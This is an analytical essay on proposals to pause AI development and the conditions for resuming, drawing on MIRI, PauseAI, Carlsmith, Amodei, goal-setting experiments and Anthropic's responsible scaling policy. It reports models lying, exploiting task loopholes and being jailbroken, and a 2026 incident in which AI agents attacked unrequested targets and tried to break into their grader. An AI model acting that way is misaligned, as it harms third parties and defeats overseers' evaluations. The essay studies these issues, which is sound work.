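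Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make this case in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, and the halt might have to last for decades.

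### Why achievable safeguards may not be enough

A modern AI model's goals come from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can be certain how the resulting model would act in situations unlike its training. They add that developers have not yet solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing what developers try to block, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in a task instead of doing it. Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, passing every test that works on today's models could give a developer little evidence about the system it wants to build next.

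A regulator setting an achievable criterion also has to know which safeguards to require. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". The regulator may therefore require safeguards engineers know how to build, whether or not they address the main danger.

Suppose restarting carries a 10% risk of catastrophe from people stealing or misusing the new model, and a separate 10% risk from the model being misaligned. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Excellent security and access limits might cut the risk from theft and misuse to 1%, and the total to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 11%. The developer has then met the condition, but further spending on the same safeguards cannot bring the total below 10%. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

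Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 0.1% will find this argument much less persuasive, because the same safeguards would then remove most of the danger. It also weakens if safeguards can contain a misaligned model. Some researchers are trying to get useful work, such as alignment research, out of models that might be misaligned. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident in this plan. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and building stronger ones means taking the risk that the research is supposed to remove.

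Estimates of how long the work would take also differ between safeguards and alignment. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that information security could take years to build up, but that he could put no timeline on the breakthroughs alignment needs. Even decades "might or might not be enough time to prepare". At the time, Karnofsky worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon, on roughly the path they were then following.

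### Closing the ways out

In the model of a paused company, alignment research is a poor investment because the company gains more by lobbying, moving or waiting. Halt proposals address this mainly by making those alternatives harder.

Proponents of a halt try to leave developers no country where they could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join. They would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions if that failed. PauseAI also wants sanctions against countries that don't comply with its treaty, and says that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

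To stop secret development, Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

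Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²² operations could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. They would therefore also prohibit research that advances general AI or undermines verification. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The ban would also stop this work from competing with alignment research for their time.

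Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less confident about this in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He thinks a large coalition could monitor chips well enough to be reasonably sure, for at least a few years, that nobody was building world-ending AI, but that it would be much harder to rule out a secret, state-backed research programme. He also thinks the surveillance needed to do so would itself be frightening. He estimates that a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate. He expects a pause to slow that improvement, though AI that does AI research could speed it up.

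However, governments may be less tempted to cheat than people assume. PauseAI calls national pauses a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that if the danger is great enough, a country may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does too. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country races ahead alone and 10% if both hold back.

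Suppose a government values a world it leads at 100, a world order it shares with its rival at 70, and extinction at 0. Its rival is holding back, and it believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it races and 10% if it also holds back. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so the government has no reason to cheat. But a government that put the risk of racing at 5% would value racing at 95, and would race. Carlsmith notes that a government with beliefs like these might not even want an agreement. Whether governments are tempted to defect therefore depends partly on whether they believe the advocates about the danger.

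### Who would do the alignment research

Preventing companies from lobbying or leaving doesn't give anyone a reason to study alignment. In the earlier model, a company with neither option waits unless the prize is very large or someone shares the cost. Scher and colleagues suggest that a strong alignment research field with a years-long record of success could be one condition for lifting the restrictions, but they don't say in the main text who would fund it. PauseAI's page on how a pause could go wrong doesn't propose any funding either.

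Both proposals leave researchers something to study. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI systems and allow medium-sized training runs that follow approved methods. But inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. An alignment researcher with a new way to train models would presumably have to get it approved first, and the inspectors would have to judge whether it also made models more capable. PauseAI's exemption for particular training runs would help only if someone could assure the runs' safety in advance.

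Advocates can reply that they never meant to rely on a company's wish to restart. If nobody solves alignment, the halt continues, which they prefer to an unsafe restart. But Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might not last as long as necessary. World leaders could come to fear a secret project more than they fear building superintelligence themselves. If the halt collapsed after fifteen years in which few people had worked on alignment, the world would have gained little safety from it. The coalition could also fund alignment research, which it could presumably afford if it can put inspectors in the world's data centres.

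Carlsmith would use the time gained from a halt mainly for alignment research. He especially emphasizes research done by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A halt designed for this would have to allow access to fairly capable models and a lot of computing power, which makes it harder to enforce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to make humans more intelligent and have those people solve alignment. PauseAI lists human enhancement as a fallback. Carlsmith expects biological methods of enhancement to take more than a decade.

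### Who would declare alignment solved

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room for other powerful states. Besides the record of success in alignment research, their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry development forward. They leave the details open to debate, and their main text doesn't name a body to judge whether the science is good enough.

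If the council made that judgment, a developer would have to persuade two rival governments instead of one regulator. Lobbying would probably be less effective than in a domestic pause, giving the developer more reason to do research instead. But both governments would have an interest in restarting if they thought they could gain from it, and neither would be a neutral judge of the evidence.

Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a neutral regulator that keeps its methods secret from competitors, but Carlsmith also points out that no equally trusted body exists between the United States and China. If an American company showed its methods to international assessors, the US government would expect them to leak to China, where they could speed up any secret project. The two countries could share their methods freely, but the leader would lose its advantage. They could instead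 refuse all restarts, which would avoid the leak but leave no way to meet the exit condition. Carlsmith thinks better verification technology or a more neutral assessor might help, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

| | Scher and colleagues | PauseAI | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | US and China first, then nearly every country | All countries, by treaty | Companies through national law; states through agreement or pressure |
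| Verification | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Tracking of chip sales | Chip monitoring, adequate for at least a few years |
| Limits on capabilities research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | Supports a pause, but expects enforcement to be difficult | Doubts that rival states could verify one |
| Support for alignment research | Use of current models; no funding in the main text | Approved training runs; no funding on its page about risks | The main purpose of the halt |
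| Judge of the exit condition | Council governs; main text names no scientific judge | International agency | Neutral regulator at home; unsolved between rivals |

### What critics predict

Critics of a pause have argued since 2023 that it would make things worse. They predict that alignment researchers would lose access to new models, development would move to countries with weaker rules, and pressure to end the pause would grow until governments gave in.

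One worry is that a halt would hamper alignment research, because people learn to align AI by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and a halt would leave them with old models. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2023 that some people expected alignment research to work better on more advanced systems, but he thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models they had. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

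If Amodei is right, the critics had a good argument against a long pause in 2023, but it is weaker now because current models are, in his words, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Advocates should still worry, because a halt in 2023 would have kept researchers from these models, and a halt today might keep them from later models that would prove just as informative.

An incident in July 2026 counts against another view some critics held, that alignment was keeping up well with capabilities. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He fears a swarm with similar alignment and greater capabilities could cause catastrophic damage. The incident makes it harder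 to argue that existing alignment methods are good enough, though it doesn't show that a halt would have led to better alignment.

Karnofsky warned that if some countries paused and others didn't, many researchers might move to continue their work. He also feared that under badly enforced rules, people worried about the risks would stop while others raced ahead. Advocates answer that this is why the halt must be global, and PauseAI agrees that a national pause could be worse than none. So the disagreement is largely about whether a global agreement is possible. The training pauses of 2026 can't settle it, because they were voluntary and no law gave companies a reason to move.

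Governments' first reactions to Amodei's call for slower development give the critics some support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But this was not a clean test of the halt that advocates want, because Amodei also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions gave Chinese officials reasons to object that might not apply to a treaty between equals.

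Nora Belrose, a critic whom PauseAI quotes, warns that if a pause ended all at once, developers could suddenly train far more powerful models, and alignment methods tested on the old ones might not work. She points out that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy at least 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. PauseAI replies that it would also pause the relevant hardware improvements, and would not let anyone restart without knowing how to build safe AI on the better chips. If hardware did keep improving during the pause, an aspirational criterion would become harder to meet over time.

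### A halt that never ends

PauseAI answers the fear of a permanent taboo by stating the condition for ending the pause in advance. This would help if people forgot why they had stopped, because opponents of a restart would have to explain why a condition everyone had agreed to was no longer enough. But while nobody knows how to meet the condition, an observable sign of progress would help more. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems. There is no known date for reaching it, but outsiders could at least see whether it was getting closer.

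Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to develop superintelligence, but he doesn't expect the world to have that option, because enforcement would be too imperfect. On this view, a halt with an unreachable exit condition is more likely to break down than to last forever. PauseAI worries about the taboo because a world without advanced AI might suffer catastrophes that AI could have prevented.

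Carlsmith uses a simple model to weigh this downside of delay. If threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and safe superintelligence would remove that risk, then another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy for at least a few years. Suppose the risk from misaligned AI starts at 20% and research halves it every year. After seven years it is about 0.16%, and an eighth year would remove only 0.08 points, less than the 0.1 points that the delay would add, so development should restart. Someone who insisted on a proof might wait another twenty years, and the other threats would pose a total risk of about 2% over that time. Carlsmith therefore warns against very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof or an extremely thorough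 consensus.

But if research stalls with the risk at 20%, and another year of work would lower it by only 0.05 points, development should restart under this rule. A developer that wants to restart would therefore benefit from making alignment research look hopeless, much like the carmakers who could gain by investing too little. An aspirational criterion removes that reward, because a lack of progress never counts as a reason to restart. This may be the best incentive argument for an aspirational criterion, though it works only if developers believe that the gatekeeper will keep the halt in place.

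Karnofsky's ideal exit condition is less strict than a proof but stricter than Carlsmith's weighing of tradeoffs. He would let developers resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, then pause them again before they went beyond that point. This could take decades, but developers would face a series of smaller problems, some of which they might know how to solve. Carlsmith also prefers repeated decisions to a single pause. But unless the gatekeeper can recognize the last safe step, a series of achievable steps could lead developers to a system that nobody can align.

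### Asking for time instead

Amodei wants to slow development without making the return to full speed depend on solving alignment. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He links his plan to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call.

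Under his plan, companies would keep training models, but more slowly. Outside evaluators with much the same access as employees would check whether each company followed its safety practices and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Companies know how to do much of this, and Anthropic has committed to letting the evaluators in. The evaluators might also notice if a company spent the extra time preparing its next big model instead of studying alignment. But a limit based on time would expire whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

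Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a slowdown of a year or two is far too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years. He quotes Amodei's follow-up essay of November 2026, in which Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great and developers can make it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei has to believe good engineering and moderate caution are enough, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

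A delay can also slow development much less than it seems to. Lifland's group estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Even if this began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, Lifland's group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a company could comply with a required delay and slow down only a little.

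Lifland would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, possibly the one Scher and colleagues propose. He wants to prevent dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, which is an aspirational criterion. But he would let development resume, as slowly as possible, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. American developers could therefore also try to restart by persuading their government that China will never agree.

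## Experiments on attainable, difficult and impossible goals

The economic models assume that a paused company works on whatever brings the best return. Psychologists have studied effort more directly by giving people goals of varying difficulty and measuring what they do.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed the best-known theory of how goals affect performance. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, summarize the nearly 400 studies that Locke and Latham reviewed in 1990. In those studies, people with a specific, difficult goal usually outperformed people told only to do their best. This was true of mental tasks, such as solving anagrams, and physical ones, such as sewing and sit-ups.

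Locke and Latham later stated that performance rises linearly with the difficulty of a goal as long as the person is committed to it, can reach it and has no conflicting goals (quoted in *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). A developer that wants to restart can meet an achievable criterion and is probably committed to doing so. It may be just as committed to meeting an aspirational criterion, but it lacks the ability.

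The theory supports the claim that people work hardest towards goals that are hard but within reach. It also suggests that the goal should be very hard, because performance keeps rising until people reach the limit of their ability. A gatekeeper following this advice would demand the strongest safeguards developers could build. But it would have to know what they could build, and developers have reasons to hide that.

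The comparison with "do your best" is limited evidence about aspirational criteria. "Until alignment is solved" is also vague, but it is extremely demanding. Although someone who only has to do their best can't fail, a developer that must solve alignment stays paused until it succeeds.

Specific goals can also backfire on complex tasks. Ordóñez and colleagues describe an air traffic control simulation in which a performance goal interfered with learning the job. People who concentrate on a target may not experiment enough to find a better method. For complex work, Locke and Latham therefore recommend learning goals, where people aim to discover ways of doing a task rather than reach a certain score.

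Researchers are still looking for a method of aligning AI, but a gatekeeper could set an achievable criterion that produces alignment research. For example, it could require a developer to try five ways of detecting deception in its models and publish what went wrong with each, which the developer would know how to do. But meeting this criterion would only show that the developer had done the research, and its next model might still be unsafe.

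### When people fall one word short

Schweitzer and colleagues studied what people do when they miss a goal and nobody seems to be checking. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as possible from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do their best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they reached it.

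The students then marked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put their unsigned workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes. Students in the third group started with $14 in an envelope and returned whatever they hadn't earned. Unknown to the students, a final round used a different set of letters for each of them, so the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet.

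| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds with nine or more words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overclaimed at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims after making exactly eight words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

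Students with a goal were more likely to overclaim, even when they earned no money by it. Payment seemed to increase the effect, but the difference between the paid and unpaid groups with goals was not statistically significant. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern, because careless students should have underclaimed about as often as they overclaimed. The students doing their best did roughly that, but those with goals erred mostly in their own favour.

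Most students were honest, and the payment may have helped some reach the goal more often. Paid students reached nine words in a share of rounds about 12 percentage points higher than students told to do their best, and claimed to have reached it in a share about 20 points higher. On these figures, more than half of the extra claims were true. However, the average number of words didn't differ significantly between the groups, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

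The false claims came mainly from students who had nearly succeeded. Students with a goal who admitted some misses and lied about others averaged 5.0 words in the rounds they reported honestly and 7.5 in the rounds they lied about. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss more painful to admit. They advise managers to be especially watchful when employees are close to a goal or a deadline.

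We might therefore expect a developer to overstate its safeguards when it has nearly met an achievable criterion. If it has to block 95% of attempted attacks and its own tests show 94%, it could easily decide that a few of the failures shouldn't count. This temptation is weaker with an aspirational criterion, such as solving alignment, because the developer can't know that it is one point short. But it could also call alignment "solved" without anyone being able to check the claim, whereas the students' word counts could be checked.

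The students also preferred lying to stealing. Any of the paid students could have kept all $14, but only one took more than their own claims allowed, and only by $1. The others claimed to have reached the goal before taking the payment. By analogy, a company that would never openly breach a pause might still exaggerate the evidence that it had met the exit condition.

The experiment made cheating unusually safe. Schweitzer and colleagues note that goals may not significantly increase dishonesty when other people can see the results and hold someone accountable. The students were most like a developer that runs its own tests and declares its own safeguards sufficient. An outside auditor with access to the raw results should make overclaiming much harder. Commitment to the goal was no substitute for such checks. More committed students made more words, but those who overclaimed were not significantly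 less committed than those who didn't.

### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez and colleagues argue that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, with careful doses and a warning label. For example, Ford wanted the Pinto to go on sale in 1970, weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Ford met those goals, but managers had signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car could catch fire when another vehicle hit it. At Sears, a sales target of $147 an hour led car repair staff to overcharge customers and do unnecessary work.

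They also cite an experiment by Staw and Boettger, who asked students to proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a business school's brochure, that contained grammatical mistakes and obvious content errors. Students told to correct either the grammar or the content were less likely to fix both kinds of error than students told to do their best. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pay causes this kind of neglect, but in this experiment a narrow instruction was enough.

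A developer working through a specific list of safeguards covering theft, monitoring and access may overlook a danger that the list doesn't mention. A broader condition might keep the developer's attention on safety as a whole, as long as the developer still thought the effort was worthwhile.

Locke and Latham objected in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). According to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*, they accused their critics of poor scholarship and of relying too heavily on anecdotes. They were less dismissive of the experiment with the seven letters. Their opponents quote their response in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009): "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?"

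Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that it wasn't typical, but said this was because most goal-setting experiments give people no chance to cheat. This is a good answer, because an experiment in which the researcher counts the words can't show whether people would have lied about the number. But Locke and Latham were also right that stories of corporate disasters can't show how often goals do harm, since many companies set sales targets without defrauding anyone.

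A later study, reported in Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, found that a series of high goals can exhaust people and lead to unethical behavior. Karnofsky's ideal of repeated pauses may have this drawback. However, *Motivated to disengage*, a still later paper on how high goals lead to misconduct, calls this literature "nascent".

### Goals that look impossible

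Management researchers use the term "stretch goal" for something close to an aspirational criterion. Wendy Hirsch's *Which type of goal has the greatest impact on performance?* explains how Sim Sitkin and his colleagues define the term. A stretch goal is beyond what an organization can do with its current knowledge and abilities, and the organization doesn't know how to reach it. Whether a goal is a stretch goal therefore depends on the organization pursuing it.

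Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011), in *The paradox of stretch goals*, theorize that such goals help organizations that have recently done well and have resources to spare, because these can recover from failed experiments. But struggling organizations find such goals most attractive, even though they are least able to bear the risk. If this is right, a rich developer early in a pause is better placed to attempt alignment than one that has already lost customers and investors, as could happen in a long pause.

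In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017), Gary, Yang and colleagues tested stretch goals in a business simulation. Participants ran a start-up in an established industry, with either a moderate or a stretch goal for its financial performance. They worked in teams in the first experiment and alone in the second, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*.

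INFORMS's *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance* (2017) reports that about 80% of participants with stretch goals missed them. A few probably did better than they would have with a moderate goal, but these goals didn't improve performance overall. Stretch goals made participants more willing to take risks and less committed to the goal, and results were worse after adjusting for risk. Many participants set themselves easier goals instead, and some who were close to bankruptcy just tried to survive.

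Gary and colleagues explain how people give up on a goal. They treat the level a manager actually aims for, A, as a weighted average of the official goal, G, and current performance, P:

A = wG + (1 − w)P

Here w is the manager's commitment to the official goal, from 0 to 1. Suppose the goal is a profit of $100 million and the company makes $40 million. With w at 0.9, the manager aims for $94 million. After repeated failures, w might fall to 0.3. The manager would then aim for $58 million and feel much closer to success, although profits haven't changed.

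A paused developer can't restart by privately lowering its aims, because the gatekeeper still applies the official condition. It could stop trying and wait, or ask the gatekeeper to accept an easier one. The participants couldn't negotiate their goals, so the experiment probably understates how much of its effort a developer would put into changing an impossible condition.

Supporters of stretch goals argue that they force people to find new methods instead of refining old ones, and alignment may well need new methods. But Gary and colleagues point out that searching far from familiar methods often fails, especially when many factors interact and results come slowly. Participants could at least see whether their company was making money, but alignment researchers may not have such a clear signal. There is also little evidence that stretch goals make people more inventive. *Using Stretch Goals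 to Boost Team Creativity?* (2026) describes the evidence for teams as "surprisingly scarce".

Famous successes are a poor guide because writers usually choose them after the fact and leave out the companies that aimed just as high and failed. Still, a few large successes can sometimes make up for many failures. INFORMS gives the example of venture capital, where the biggest winners can pay for all the losers. Similarly, if one developer solved alignment and published the solution, everyone could benefit even if the others failed. A government might therefore reasonably fund many long shots in alignment research, even though each developer would probably do better with a nearer target. This reasoning applies only to research that can fail safely, not to risky training runs, where one disaster could outweigh any number of successes.

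### From individuals to AI companies

Most of the classic experiments measure how well individuals do a short task they already understand, whereas an exit condition applies to a company whose executives, lawyers and researchers may want different things. Executives might lose interest in solving alignment while researchers continue because they care about the problem. Ordóñez and colleagues cite evidence that goals can weaken this kind of motivation, so a strict target could discourage people who would have done the work without one.

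The experiments also usually compare goals of different difficulty for the same task, whereas a gatekeeper choosing between an achievable and an aspirational criterion is often choosing between different tasks. For example, a developer might work twice as hard on security as it would on alignment and still not reduce the greater danger. Gatekeepers can use goal-setting research to help predict how much work each condition will produce, but not to determine which work is needed.

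Finally, participants in most of this research did not set their own goals, while a company that pauses voluntarily chooses its own condition for restarting. Ordóñez and colleagues note that people are more committed to goals they help to set, but may be tempted to set easy ones. They describe how a chief executive whose bonus depends on meeting targets could mix easy targets with ones too hard to seriously attempt, so that the targets look suitably demanding on average. A developer could do the same by promising a few familiar safeguards soon and a solution to alignment later.

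## What happened inside Anthropic under near and distant safeguard targets

For more than two years from September 2023, Anthropic worked towards both a near target and a distant one under its responsible scaling policy. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards, which engineers broadly knew how to build, for models with a certain level of dangerous capability. For more capable models, it required higher tiers of safeguards that nobody knew how to reach.

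The fullest account of how Anthropic responded comes from Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its own policy. He described the results in February 2026. He was well placed to observe them but is not neutral, because he led the revision that Anthropic released that month, had been pushing for it for about a year, and was explaining why it was right. He reports his impressions rather than hours worked or money spent. There is also no control group, since no similar company had only the near target or only the distant one.

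### The near target

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also needed these safeguards if Anthropic couldn't show that the model was well short of that ability.

The safeguards consisted of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard required Anthropic to work out how people might misuse the model, build several layers of defence, have testers attack them, and quickly fix any jailbreak, which is a way of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. The security standard required Anthropic to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not state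 programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected this security work to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic knew how to do most of this. In October 2024 it published a plan with four layers of defence against misuse and 17 kinds of security control, many of which it already had. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the ASL-3 standard in place before any of its models required it, because it expected that an upcoming model might. It activated the standard in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

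The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised them largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also says it developed the classifiers to comply with ASL-3.

Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update the products whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided which customers to exempt. Anthropic also had to get the companies that offer its models on their own platforms to run the same checks. Many of the people involved were busy with other work and had their own views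 about what was dangerous.

Karnofsky thinks that without a public target, some teams would have made this a priority and others wouldn't, leaving the defence weak. A target can matter a lot even if it changes each team's behavior only moderately. To use invented numbers, if six teams each independently have an 80% chance of doing their part, the chance that all six do it is 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%. If a public target raises each team's chance to 97%, the chance that all six do it rises to 0.97⁶ ≈ 83%.

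Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that gathering the evidence in one place showed the company where its defences were weakest. The report also affected later decisions, because when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This pressure was mild, but it continued after Anthropic had met the target, when a developer that only wanted to pass would have had no reason to do more.

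Anthropic says it was able to implement ASL-3 alone and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Its *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated system for finding jailbreaks with the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The comparison paired each of eight questions about biological weapons with each of three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. This should help Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, but the comparison doesn't measure how many attacks the classifiers stop or how many weaknesses remain.

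Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very similar to its policy. However, he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, because the company might have done more good by defending moderately well against a wider range of misuse.

Even an achievable requirement can waste effort if it measures the wrong thing. The first version of the policy required a comprehensive round of tests every three months. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted to finishing one round three days late and said the delay had led to better tests. It extended the interval to six months because the three-month deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods.

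### A mixed result for security

Karnofsky thinks the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he considers good. He is less sure about how the company used that capacity. Much of the work went into a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

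He accepts some of the blame because he had emphasized protecting weights. This is a milder version of the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker neglects whatever the employer doesn't reward. Anthropic was free to make the dull improvements, but it had publicly named the theft of weights as the thing to prevent.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it didn't cover theft by such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met this less strict requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

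Anthropic settled the question in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to follow from a jailbreak than a theft. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to this threat.

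This is a substantive argument, and the old requirement may well have been a mistake. But the timing resembles that of the students who were one word short of their goal. A developer close to meeting a criterion has a strong reason to notice flaws in the part it hasn't met, and Anthropic was judging itself. An outside judge might have accepted the same argument, but Anthropic would have had to persuade someone who didn't need the model released.

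### The distant targets

Version 2.2 also named two thresholds that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards or stronger. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic left the description of these safeguards to a later update, and said only that ASL-4 security would protect model weights from theft by "state-level adversaries". For AI R&D-5, it also expected to need a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

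Karnofsky says that people generally took this to mean keeping out state-backed hackers, and perhaps also making the models resistant to jailbreaks by them. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such strong defences in that time unless Anthropic stopped developing AI, perhaps for years, or restricted its models heavily enough to have a similar effect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

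The evidence that the security target was out of reach is good but not conclusive. Karnofsky and Anthropic both cite a report in which the research organization RAND says that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable attackers. In version 3.4, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry use security roughly at SL4, one level lower, even for models that can automate AI research. ASL-4 might therefore have been easier to reach than the comparison with SL5 suggests, although two years could still have been too short.

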